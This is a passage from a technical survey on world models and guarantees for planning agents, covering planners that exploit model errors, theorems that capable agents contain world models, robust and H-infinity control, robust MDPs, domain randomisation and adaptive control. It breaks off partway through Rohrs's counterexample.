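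Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round. With the DINO-WM model, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted outcome kept getting closer to the goal throughout. The plan after 30 rounds failed on about half of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved earlier, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%.

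On the door task, scores computed from the model's own predictions separated good plans from bad ones little better than chance. Some of the bad plans used unusually large actions, but keeping all actions within the range of the training data reduced the share of lost problems only from 52% to 37%.

A different check worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer, from two consecutive latent states, the total action that led from the first to the second. The planner then penalised plans whose actions did not match the states the model predicted. Success on the door task after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%. Much of the trouble on that task came from training data in which the recorded positions disagreed with the images, and a model retrained on corrected positions reached 82%. Replanning, which real robots normally do, did not remove the problem. On a task where a robot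 arm moves a cube, the check raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found a clear model error in a similar cube task. When the gripper missed the cube, the model predicted that the cube would still stick to the arm, and the planner chose actions that relied on this error. More search could not help because the error was in the model. The researchers instead ran the planner, recorded what happened, and retrained both the model and the planner. Success on the harder problems rose from 83% to 89% with one world model and from 67% to 85% with another. This works because it collects data from the situations the planner reaches, but it requires letting the system fail first, and the paper does not establish when the problem will return.

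### Can training guarantee a faithful model?

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a guarantee about the model itself. The paper assumes that a few hidden quantities, such as an object's position and speed, determine what the camera records, through an unknown and possibly very complicated process. LeJEPA trains the network that turns images into latent states. It rewards the network for giving similar latent states to related images, such as nearby frames of a video, and forces the latent states as a whole to follow a Gaussian distribution. Without the second requirement, the network could give every image the same latent state.

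The theorem assumes that the hidden quantities are independent and Gaussian, and that each keeps a fraction ρ of its value from one image to the next, with random noise making up the difference. If training succeeds perfectly, the latent state is the list of true quantities, up to a rotation or reflection. The proof splits the network's output, as a function of the hidden quantities, into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between related images, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. For ρ = 0.9 these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part therefore makes the latent states of related images less similar, so the best network's output is linear in the hidden quantities.

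A rotated description is good enough for some planning. If the cost depends only on something that rotation doesn't change, such as distance from a target, planning with the rotated quantities gives the same actions and the same total cost. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each hidden quantity separately, which this kind of planning doesn't require.

Klindt and colleagues prove that within a broad class of worlds, where the hidden quantities are independent and change by a fixed rule plus noise, the linear guarantee holds only if those quantities are Gaussian. They also tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, the true angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the latent state. When the angles came from recordings of the arm pursuing goals, they never explained more than 50%, and plans made with the resulting model were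 worse. The recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most.

This limitation matters for robots because most of their data come from purposeful behaviour. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by something close to random exploration, which a driverless car can't do on a public road. They also prove that the guarantee weakens only gradually when training is imperfect, but that result still assumes Gaussian quantities. The theorem covers only the description of the current state. The system still has to learn how its actions change that state, and errors in what it learns build up, and planners tend to choose plans that rely on them, as described above.

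### Simulators and the real world

In the planning experiments above, the "real" outcomes came from a simulator. A physical robot also has to cope with what the simulator leaves out. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) list sensor noise, lighting, weather, wear, unexpected human behaviour and unusual physics as reasons why a system that does well in simulation may fail outside it.

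The brief's main finding on measurement is that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Older tests such as VBench score how good a generated video looks and how smoothly it moves, but not whether it obeys physical laws. VideoPhy and PhyGenBench do test physical common sense, and WorldArena also tests whether a model is useful for training robots and planning their behaviour. According to the brief, leading models still fail to keep basic physics consistent, and a high score can hide weak physical reasoning. The brief is a review for policymakers and reports no measurements of its own, but the theory above supports this finding. A benchmark score is an average over scenes that the testers chose, whereas the simulation lemma needs an error bound for every state and action, because a planner may choose actions that lead to the scenes where the model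 is worst.

Zhang and colleagues also warn against training and testing a system in the same learned model. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and still score well when tested in the same model. Until there are independent ways to check such models, the researchers want regulators to keep requiring rigorous field tests, and to continue monitoring after deployment because even good tests miss rare conditions.

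## Whether competence is possible without a world model

One possible reason to build agents without world models is that planners can exploit the models' errors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), he held that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without explicit representations of the world.

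A car can steer by the rule u = −0.79x without carrying an equation for the road. However, the engineers used a world model to choose 0.79, and the proof of stability is about that model, so the guarantee still depends on it. People have also long suspected that any competent machine contains a model, whether or not anyone put one there.

### Two early theorems

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system that produces an event S, such as a gust of wind, and a regulator that responds with an action R. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of its unpredictability. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the event, R = h(S), with no randomness.

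To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to an event with one action and sometimes with another, and that the two actions lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it needs only one of them.

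Conant and Ashby call the function h a model of the system. Wentworth's post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* suggests that their paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that the proof assumes the regulator observes S perfectly. The regulator therefore doesn't have to reconstruct anything. Richens and colleagues add that h may be constant, in which case the "model" is the same action every time. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a car that hits the same barrier every day has a perfectly predictable outcome. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but consider them unnecessarily complex.

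The internal model principle, which Wikipedia traces to B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham in 1976, is narrower but more solid. In its basic form, it applies to linear systems with a persistent disturbance. If a controller completely removes the resulting error, and still does so when the system's parameters change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

For example, suppose a steady crosswind pushes the car 10 cm sideways at every step. With u = −0.79x and b = 1, the car settles 17 cm from the middle. If the controller also keeps a running total z of its past errors and steers by u = −0.79x − 0.1z, the car settles in the middle, because z can stop changing only when x is zero. This works for any steady wind and any grip b between about 0.29 and 2.97. When there is no error, z stays constant, as the wind does, and in that sense z is a model of the wind,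 though not of the car or the road. Without z, the controller could cancel the wind only if it knew both the wind and the grip exactly.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about the kind of model planners need, an estimate of the transition probabilities.

- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from every state to every other, and it always sees the current state.
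- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Each subgoal names some states and actions, one of which must occur now, at the next step or eventually. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
- The agent accepts any such goal as an input, and always acts in the same way given the same goal and history.
- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ is a form of regret.

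From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate every transition probability p with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the warehouse robot drops its box on a fifth of its fast carries, and an engineer wants to infer this rate from the robot's choices. For each number k, the engineer sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways. It can flash a green light and then make 100 fast carries with at most k drops, or flash a red light and then make 100 fast carries with more than k drops. The robot can't influence the drops, so an optimal robot flashes the light for the likelier result. The chance of at most k drops is 46% for k = 19 and 56% for k = 20, so the robot switches from red to green at k = 20. The engineer concludes that the drop rate is about 20%, and only needs to see which light the robot flashes, not the carries.

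These goals have depth 201, with two subgoals for each carry and one for the light. At that depth, the formula limits the error to 0.04 for an optimal robot. If δ = 0.5, the robot may switch anywhere between k = 18 and k = 22, and the error limit rises to 0.057. For any δ below 1, the error limit approaches zero as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it meets its regret bound on deep enough goals.

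The theorem is weaker for rare events. If the robot drops a box once in 2,000 carries, the limit on the error at depth 201 is about 0.002, more than four times the true probability. A robot that put the drop rate at zero would answer all of these 100-carry questions the same way as one that put it at one in 200. As the previous section showed, the rare events that matter most for total reward are irreversible, and the theorem's first premise excludes irreversible events.

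Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no model. If every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal, so an observer cannot infer those effects from the agent's choices.

They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, and the goals had depths from 10 to 600. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still worked on average. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the mean error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, it never fell below about 0.155, presumably because they had learned so little. Each agent learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure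 can recover an existing model but doesn't test whether model-free agents acquire one.

### Prediction and causation

Richens and Everitt (2024) earlier proved a similar theorem, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, about an agent that pursues one objective while its environment changes. Such an agent needs a causal model, which specifies what will happen if someone intervenes as well as which things usually occur together.

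Suppose a road is icy on 10% of days, and a warning lamp in the car lights up on 90% of icy days and 10% of other days. A purely predictive model is a table of how often each combination of ice and lamp occurs. In the table, the risk of ice is 1.2% when the lamp is off. If a mechanic disconnects the lamp, it is always off, but the risk of ice is 10% because the lamp has no effect on the road. The table can't show this, because it would fit equally well if the lamp caused the ice, and in that case disconnecting the lamp would reduce the risk to 1.2%.

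An agent's choices can reveal which causal model it has. Suppose the car should slow down when the risk of ice exceeds 20%. The engineers tell the agent that the lamp is disconnected and that, with probability q, someone has also iced the road. An agent with the right causal model slows down once q exceeds 0.11, while one that relies on the table waits until q exceeds 0.19.

Richens and Everitt generalise this to every change that alters a variable without regard to the others, and to every random mixture of such changes. If the agent's regret is small in all these cases, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its reward. For small regret, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as those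 where a variable affects the spread of the reward but not its average. They also prove the converse, that an agent can use an approximate causal model to find policies with low regret.

The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as the choice of the car's speed, which doesn't affect the ice. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude from the 2024 and 2025 theorems that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

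### How much the theorems demand

These theorems apply only to very versatile agents. Each question to the warehouse robot, written out in full, lists all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of drops and successful carries. Richens and Everitt's agent must handle changes to every relevant variable, although it knows which change has occurred.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that much simpler goals are enough. For example, the robot could choose between dropping the box on its next fast carry and keeping hold of it for the next s fast carries. An optimal robot with p = 0.2 keeps hold when s = 7 but drops the box when s = 8, so p must lie between 0.188 and 0.203. With goals that offer only two sequences, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. This answers much of the objection about the number of goals, but the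 agent still has to be good at long goals.

Cifuentes also allows agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. A robot that chooses between the two lights by tossing a coin has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing.

Another objection is that real agents rarely see the full state. Cifuentes proves that the theorem holds even for agents that see nothing at all, but the result is less impressive because the proof relies on goals with no deadline. The agent only needs to know which bet is better. After that first choice, it can move at random and will eventually make every attempt the goal requires. Cifuentes acknowledges that such an agent may achieve a goal without realising it, and that the result might not hold if slowness were penalised. If the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of to the true state, an optimal agent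 may not need to know the underlying world.

An agent can contain a model without using it. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem would apply to a huge table that lists the best action for every goal and history, although the table never predicts anything. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model, even if no model is apparent. If "having a model" means only this, we learn little about how an agent works from knowing that it has one.

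### Agents that have to work out where they are

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, June 2026) considers agents that aren't told which environment they are in and have only their own history to go by. If two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories when it reaches that state, because with the same memory and the same goal it would act the same way.

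This requires far less memory than a world model, perhaps a single bit. To derive a world model, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is good enough to estimate the values of certain test goals. They then prove that a decoder can recover the approximate effects of each action from the memory. But the value of a test goal is by definition an average over the possible next states, so this assumption comes close to the conclusion.

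The experiment testing the theory used a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent has to reach the upper or the lower end, and in one of two versions the up and down controls are reversed. Agents without memory succeeded in 19% of episodes, less than the 50% they could have achieved by guessing. An agent that remembered its last few steps succeeded in 88%, and agents with recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, succeeded in 75% to 78%. A recurrent agent that also received the version as an input did no better than 78%, so training difficulties probably explain some of the failures.

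When the agents first reached the fork, the researchers could not tell from the agents' internal states which version they were in. After the agents with memory had tried one arm and come back, a simple classifier could identify the version from those states at least 97% of the time. This kind of learning would not work in "Heaven or Hell", where the first choice is final.

### What follows for guarantees

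Most of these theorems prove that an agent that performs well must have a world model. A guarantee of competence needs the converse, that an agent with such a model will perform well. The theorems can still show when a guarantee must fail.

Suppose the robot's gripper wears out, p rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the robot doesn't learn from this. At k = 20 it still flashes the green light and bets on at most 20 drops in 100 carries. The chance of that is now about 1 in 60,000, while the other bet is almost certain to succeed. This happens whether the robot chose its bet by planning with an explicit model or by following habits learned by trial and error. Model error can therefore affect model-free agents too, and nobody can find it by reading the model because they have no explicit model to read.

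Richens and colleagues suggest making capable agents safer by extracting their models. However, the error limit depends on δ, and verifying δ would require already knowing the environment. They point out that if the agent instead acts nearly optimally by its own beliefs, the procedure extracts those beliefs, whether or not they are true. Engineers could then compare an extracted drop rate of 0.2 with the 40 drops they count in 100 carries.

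Brooks's slogan fits best when a system has a single task and quick feedback. The rule u = −0.79x stabilises every car whose growth factor minus 0.79 times its grip lies between −1 and 1. Because the same rule works for all these cars, one proof of stability can cover them all, and we can infer very little about any particular car or road from the rule.

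## Guarantees that hold for a whole set of models

The rule u = −0.79x stabilises every car with a grip between about 0.25 and 2.8, although the engineers designed it for a grip of 1. Robust design aims for this kind of result. The engineer replaces the nominal model (the single best guess) with a model set, also called an uncertainty set, and proves the property for every member. The operational guarantee then follows if the real environment behaves like some member of the set, even if nobody knows which one.

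Suppose the car's grip b can be anywhere from b_min to b_max. Under the rule u = −kx, the factor 1.2 − kb must lie between −1 and 1 for every grip in that range, so k must be above 0.2/b_min and below 2.2/b_max. Because the same Lyapunov function, V = x², works for every grip in the range, the proof also covers a road whose grip changes from step to step within it. But a suitable k exists only if b_max is less than 11 times b_min.

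Within that limit, the engineer can choose the gain with the lowest worst-case cost. The table uses the same cost as before, x² + u² per step, for a car that starts 1 m off the middle.

| Grip the design allows for | Gain k | Highest cost in the set | Cost on a dry road (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.79 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.17 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 to 1 | 2.00 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 2.18 | 160 | 160 |

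A car designed for ice steers so hard on a dry road that it overshoots the middle at every step. If the set of models goes down to 0.2, the car's loss on a dry road, where it probably spends most of its time, is seven times the minimum.

### Gain and phase margins

Engineers used simpler measures of robustness long before they computed worst cases like these. The gain margin is how far the strength of a feedback loop can rise or fall before the loop becomes unstable. For the car with k = 0.79, the limits are 0.25 and 2.8 times the assumed grip. Engineers often give gain margins in decibels, where a factor of 2 is about 6 dB. The phase margin is the smallest shift in timing that makes the loop unstable, measured in degrees of a cycle. The car's phase margin is about 56°, at a frequency where one time step is about 41° of a cycle. The car therefore stays stable if its steering acts one step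 late, but not two steps late.

Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, quote military specifications that required such margins in piloted aircraft, to allow for modelling errors, wear and maintenance mistakes. They also describe a 1977 result by Safonov and Athans, which guarantees that a linear quadratic regulator that measures the full state stays stable if its gain falls by half (6 dB) or rises without limit, or if its phase shifts by up to 60°. This holds for every linear system, provided the regulator acts continuously and the cost function penalises each actuator separately. The car corrects its course only once per step, so it tolerates slightly less than 60° of phase shift and only a limited rise in gain.

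These margins allow for one kind of change at a time. If the car's steering acts one step late, the highest grip it can tolerate drops from 2.8 to 1.27. Margins can be more misleading for machines with several loops. In an example from Lehtomaki and colleagues, two loops each tolerate any increase in gain when tested alone. But if slightly more than 8% of one control signal leaks into the other with the wrong sign, the system becomes unstable.

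### Doyle's counterexample

Few machines can measure their full state, so the regulator usually has to act on a Kalman filter's estimate, as in the separation principle. Engineers call this combination linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that it has no guaranteed margins at all. His system has two state variables, and the sensor measures only the first:

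ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w and v are random noise with intensities σ and 1, and the cost rate is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The actuator's strength is m, which the designer assumes is 1. The optimal regulator is then u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both state estimates, x̂₁ and x̂₂, by d times the difference between the measurement and its predicted value, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

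Suppose the true m is not exactly 1 and the controller doesn't know this. The regulator and filter together form a system with four state variables, and it can be stable only if all the coefficients of a certain polynomial are positive. Two of them depend on m, which gives these conditions:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

For q = σ = 60, both d and f are 10. The upper condition becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, so m must be above 0.92. The lower one becomes 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so m must be below 1.01. An actuator 1% stronger than the designer assumed makes the loop fail. If the same regulator measured both states directly, it would be stable for every m above 0.2.

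The filter causes the problem because it predicts the effect of each action using m = 1. Its estimate therefore wrongly treats the extra push as a change in the state, and the regulator reacts to that error. Raising q and σ can bring both limits arbitrarily close to 1, yet engineers had often raised these values in the hope of making a design less sensitive to errors.

Sigurd Skogestad, a specialist in process control, later asked Doyle whether the problem had disappeared from practice because engineers who choose reasonable design weights rarely meet it. Skogestad's calculations support this only in part. In Doyle's system, no choice of q and σ raises the upper limit on m above 1.0625. His system is unusual in that the same noise enters both states. If the designer instead designs the filter for noise that enters only through the actuator, with an intensity of 10¹², the loop tolerates any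 m from 0.47 to 167. With an intensity of 1, the range is still only 0.91 to 1.08.

Good weights can restore the margins, but in this case the designer has to deliberately give the filter a false description of the noise. Lehtomaki and colleagues describe this as a general method, which works for a broad class of systems but not all. Skogestad also noted that most stability proofs for model predictive control assume exact measurements of every state, so they don't rule out Doyle's problem in a machine that has to estimate its state.

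### The small-gain theorem and H-infinity control

Doyle's example changes a single number, but real machines also have unmodelled dynamics, such as a frame that bends or a motor that responds slowly. The small-gain theorem, which goes back to work by George Zames in the 1960s, covers these too. The engineer divides the loop into a known part M, which includes the controller, and an unknown part Δ. The gain of each part is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If both parts are stable on their own and

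gain(M) × gain(Δ) < 1,

then the whole loop is stable. Call the product r. A disturbance that travels once around the loop comes back at no more than r times its original size, then r², then r³, and all these echoes add up to at most 1/(1 − r) times the original. The proof needs no other information about Δ, which may be nonlinear or change over time.

For a linear system, this gain is called the H-infinity norm:

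‖M‖∞ = the maximum over all frequencies ω of |M(ω)|,

where |M(ω)| is the factor by which M amplifies a steady wave of frequency ω. For the car, let the real effect of a steering command be u + Δ(u) instead of u. M is then the path from an error in the steering effect back to the next command. With k = 0.79, its peak is 0.79/0.59, or 1.34, for very slow waves. So the car is stable whenever the gain of Δ is below 1/1.34, which is 0.75. This covers any grip from 0.25 to 1.75, and also any lag or vibration that distorts the steering by less than 75% at every frequency.

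The test is conservative, meaning that it excludes some harmless errors. For example, a delay of one step can distort a fast wave by 200%, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although the car would remain stable. Lehtomaki and colleagues warn that their closely related test is also conservative, because some of the errors that would destabilise a machine in theory can never occur physically.

H-infinity control, developed in the 1980s, minimises the peak. An LQG design minimises an average over frequencies, so it can leave a high peak at some frequency. For the car, the best gain is k = 1.2, which lowers the peak to 1.2. The car then tolerates errors of up to 83%, and no linear controller can do better. On a dry road, the quantity that the regulator minimises is a quarter higher with this gain than with the regulator.

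Models tend to predict slow movements well and fast ones badly, so engineers usually set a limit δ(ω) on the error at each frequency ω and require |M(ω)| < 1/δ(ω). At frequencies where the model gives no information about the timing of the response, the loop must not amplify signals.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The same idea applies to decision processes. Suppose we know from the warehouse robot's logs only that the probability of dropping a box at the fast speed is between 0.1 and 0.2. Always going fast then has a total cost between 8.3 and 15.3, while always going slowly has a total cost of 10. The robust choice is to go slowly, although its total cost is 1.7 higher than that of going fast if the true probability is 0.1.

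Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents the general theory. The designer looks for the policy whose worst cost over the uncertainty set is lowest. It helps to imagine an opponent who picks the worst transition probabilities in the set. In the simplest case, the optimal values satisfy a robust version of the Bellman equation:

J(s) = min over a of max over p in P(s, a) of [ c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) J(s′) ],

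where P(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for action a in state s. Value iteration still works and converges as fast as before. If the designer builds the set from data so that it contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the promised worst-case cost holds with at least 95% confidence too.

This equation requires rectangularity, which means that the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently. This condition is often unrealistic. Suppose dry air makes boxes slip in one aisle and damp air makes them slip in another. No level of humidity is bad in both aisles, but a rectangular set must include a warehouse where both are bad. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), such sets can therefore produce overly conservative policies. A weaker form of rectangularity lets the opponent's choices for different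 actions in the same state depend on each other. The best policy may then have to choose its actions partly at random.

Without rectangularity, it can be NP-hard to compute or even approximate the worst-case reward of one fixed policy. Grand-Clément's proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network has a closed route that visits every point exactly once. The n states are the network's points, and the agent earns 1 each time it visits its home state. The opponent chooses the transition probabilities along the links, but the probabilities of moving into each state must also add up to 1. This condition ties the states together, so the set isn't rectangular. It also means that the agent returns home after at most n steps on average, so its total discounted reward is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). The opponent can hold the reward down to exactly this value if and only if such a route exists.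 A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore solve the route problem quickly, which no known algorithm does for all networks.

Grand-Clément also proves that the weaker form of rectangularity is, in one sense, the minimum a designer must assume. If a closed, convex set of models lacks it, then for some choice of rewards no single policy is optimal for every distribution of starting states.

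### Training across randomised simulators

For a humanoid robot with dozens of joints, nobody can compute the worst case over a realistic set of models. Engineers usually train the policy in a simulator instead, using a method called domain randomisation, which draws new values for friction, masses, lighting and other parameters in each run. This optimises average performance over the set rather than worst-case performance.

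If the car trains on grips drawn evenly from 0.2 to 1, the best fixed gain is about 1.36. On a dry road, this gain has a loss of 2.9, compared with 13.9 for the worst-case design. On ice, at b = 0.2, its loss rises to 20.5, while the worst-case design's loss is still 13.9.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of using a linear model fitted to N experiments. One treats the estimate as exact, another guards against the worst model in a confidence region, and domain randomisation averages over that region. With plenty of data, each method's shortfall from optimal performance shrinks as 1/N. Domain randomisation matches the best possible rate up to a constant factor, while the proven bound for the worst-case method is larger. With little data, the worst-case method does better because it can stabilise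 the system from a rough estimate.

For more general simulators, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved bounds on how much worse the trained policy is than the best policy for the real world. Under mild conditions, the policy can succeed without any real-world training data. But *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) points out that the bound for uniform randomisation grows as N³ log N, where N is now the number of candidate simulators. Going from 10 candidates to 100 multiplies it by 2,000. That paper instead studies fitting the distribution of simulators to recorded data from the real system. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) notes that with many parameters, uniform sampling almost never produces a simulator close to the real world. If one draw in ten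 is close enough for a single parameter, only one in ten billion is close enough for ten independent parameters at once.

Chen, Hu and Jin also stress that the policy needs a memory. An example from Grand-Clément shows why. In each round, an agent chooses between two actions, one of which always leads to a reward, but the agent doesn't know which. Without memory, it can do no better in the worst case than choose at random every time, which earns 2.4 in total at γ = 0.9. With memory, it chooses at random once, sees whether that action led to a reward, and chooses correctly from then on, for a total of 4.3. But if the set also includes worlds where both actions succeed half the time, the guaranteed total falls back to 2.4, because remembering past results doesn't help in those worlds.

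Randomisation can also make a controller like Doyle's more robust. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) used reinforcement learning to find a controller for a discrete-time version of Doyle's system. Without randomisation of the actuator's strength, the result was a nearly optimal controller that failed if the actuator was about 1.1% too strong. Adding more random noise to the system makes the optimal controller's margins even smaller. Varying the actuator's strength at random by up to 40% during training widened the margins but worsened performance.

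In *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies entirely in simulation, with moderate random variation in friction and mass, sensor noise and random pushes. The policies then ran on real robots without further training. Boston Dynamics' Atlas, a humanoid weighing about 100 kg, performed cartwheels and an army crawl, and the four-legged Spot did continuous backflips. The team trained a separate policy for each skill and also improved the simulator's models of the motors, so randomisation alone doesn't explain these results.

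Other results show that it matters what engineers randomise. In simulated tests with changing light and camera positions, *VLK* (2026) reports that a humanoid's success at walking rose from 41% to 90% when training varied both. Varying only the light gave 87%, and varying only the camera gave 48%. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found no clear benefit from randomising the strength of the motors' response. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that very wide randomisation ranges make training diverge, so its training method widens them gradually.

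None of these robot results is a guarantee. A policy can have a low average cost and still fail badly in a few of the simulators, and the real robot may differ from all of them. *SPiDR* (2025) proves that a policy may respect a safety limit on average across the simulators but exceed it on the real system, by an amount that depends on the policy and on how far the simulators differ from reality.

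### Choosing the set

All these methods require someone to write down the set of models in advance. Lehtomaki and colleagues thought that engineers could only learn which errors to allow for through experience with real applications. *HuMBLE* (2026) is a recent example. It randomised the masses, joint friction and other properties of a simulated humanoid, but when its final policy first ran on a real Unitree G1 robot, the robot's ankles were too stiff. *HuMBLE* then added rough ground to the simulator.

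Preparing for one kind of error can also make a system more vulnerable to another. The original car, with k = 0.79, stays stable on a dry road if its steering acts one step late. With the same delay on the same road, the car designed for grips from 0.2 to 1, which has k = 2, sees its error grow by 41% per step. If the engineers add the delay to the set of models, no fixed gain works, because the car needs k above 1 on ice and below 1 on a dry road. A more complicated controller might still work. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers sets of systems that no fixed linear rule can stabilise, but that a controller with a short memory can.

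## How much ignorance feedback and adaptation can overcome

No fixed gain keeps the car stable on every road if the highest possible grip is 11 or more times the lowest. A controller that works out the grip while driving doesn't have this limit. Suppose there is no wind, and the car starts 1 m off the middle with its usual rule u = −0.79x, but the grip is 5. The correction is much too strong, and the car ends up 2.75 m away on the other side. The controller can now calculate

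b = (x(1) − 1.2x(0)) / u(0) = (−2.75 − 1.2) / (−0.79) = 5

and steer correctly from the next step on. This works for any grip except zero, even a negative one, which would mean that somebody had connected the steering backwards. But the car has already left its lane once, and a gust of wind during that step would have spoiled the estimate.

Adaptive controllers estimate unknowns from data while they operate. In *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, Guo contrasts them with robust controllers, which need a nominal model and a reliable bound on its error. Guo expects adaptive controllers to cope with more uncertainty because they learn during operation.

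### The stability theorems of the late 1970s

A simple adaptive controller shows how the proofs work. It has to bring an output y to zero, and y changes at the rate ay + bu, where u is the control input. The engineers don't know a or b, only that b is positive. The controller sets u = −Ky and increases K at the rate y², so its response to a given error keeps getting stronger as long as y is not zero.

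Let K* be any gain large enough to stabilise the machine, meaning that bK* is greater than a, and take the Lyapunov function

V = y² + b(K − K*)².

Its rate of change is

2(a − bK)y² + 2b(K − K*)y² = −2(bK* − a)y².

The actual gain K cancels out, and V falls whenever y is not zero. So y and K stay bounded, and y goes to zero. The controller works without the value of K*, which appears only in the proof, and K may settle at a different value.

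By 1980 several groups had proved similar theorems for linear systems with many state variables. Their designs usually include a reference model, which describes how the machine should respond to commands, and the controller adjusts its gains according to the difference between the machine's output and the model's.

These theorems need an assumption about the system's poles and zeros. Engineers describe a linear system by a ratio of two polynomials. The roots of the denominator are the poles, which correspond to the system's natural motions, and the roots of the numerator are the zeros. The number of poles minus the number of zeros is the relative degree. In the systems that the theorems cover, as the frequency of an input wave rises, the delay in the response approaches 90° of a cycle for each unit of relative degree. The simple machine above has a relative degree of 1, so even very strong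 feedback pushes in roughly the right direction. With a relative degree of 3, the delay passes 180° at some frequency. A push meant to reduce the error then increases it, and strong feedback makes the system unstable.

The theorems assume that the designer knows the exact relative degree and an upper limit on the number of poles. For controllers that work in discrete steps, the matching assumption is that the machine's delay is a known whole number of steps. But every real machine has small lags and vibrations that add poles, and nobody can list them all.

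### Rohrs's counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what can happen when the assumption fails. In these algorithms, each adjustable gain multiplies some signal w, such as the measured output, and changes at a rate proportional to w times the tracking error e. The adaptation therefore contributes a term of the form

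w(t) × (the sum over time of w × e)

to the control. Suppose w and e both contain the same sine wave. The square of a sine wave averages 1/2, so the sum grows steadily with time, although w and e themselves stay the same size. The adaptation loop thus has infinite gain. The small-gain theorem can't help here, because an infinite gain multiplied by any model error is never below 1. The stability proofs had avoided this difficulty by relying on phase alone, which is why they needed the relative degree.

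The infinite gain can cause instability in two ways. At a frequency where the machine delays the sine wave by 180°, each correction makes the wave larger, and the adaptation amplifies it until the loop fails. At other frequencies, the output may look harmless while the gains drift, until they are so large that the unmodelled dynamics make the system unstable.

Rohrs and colleagues simulated a machine described by

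2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

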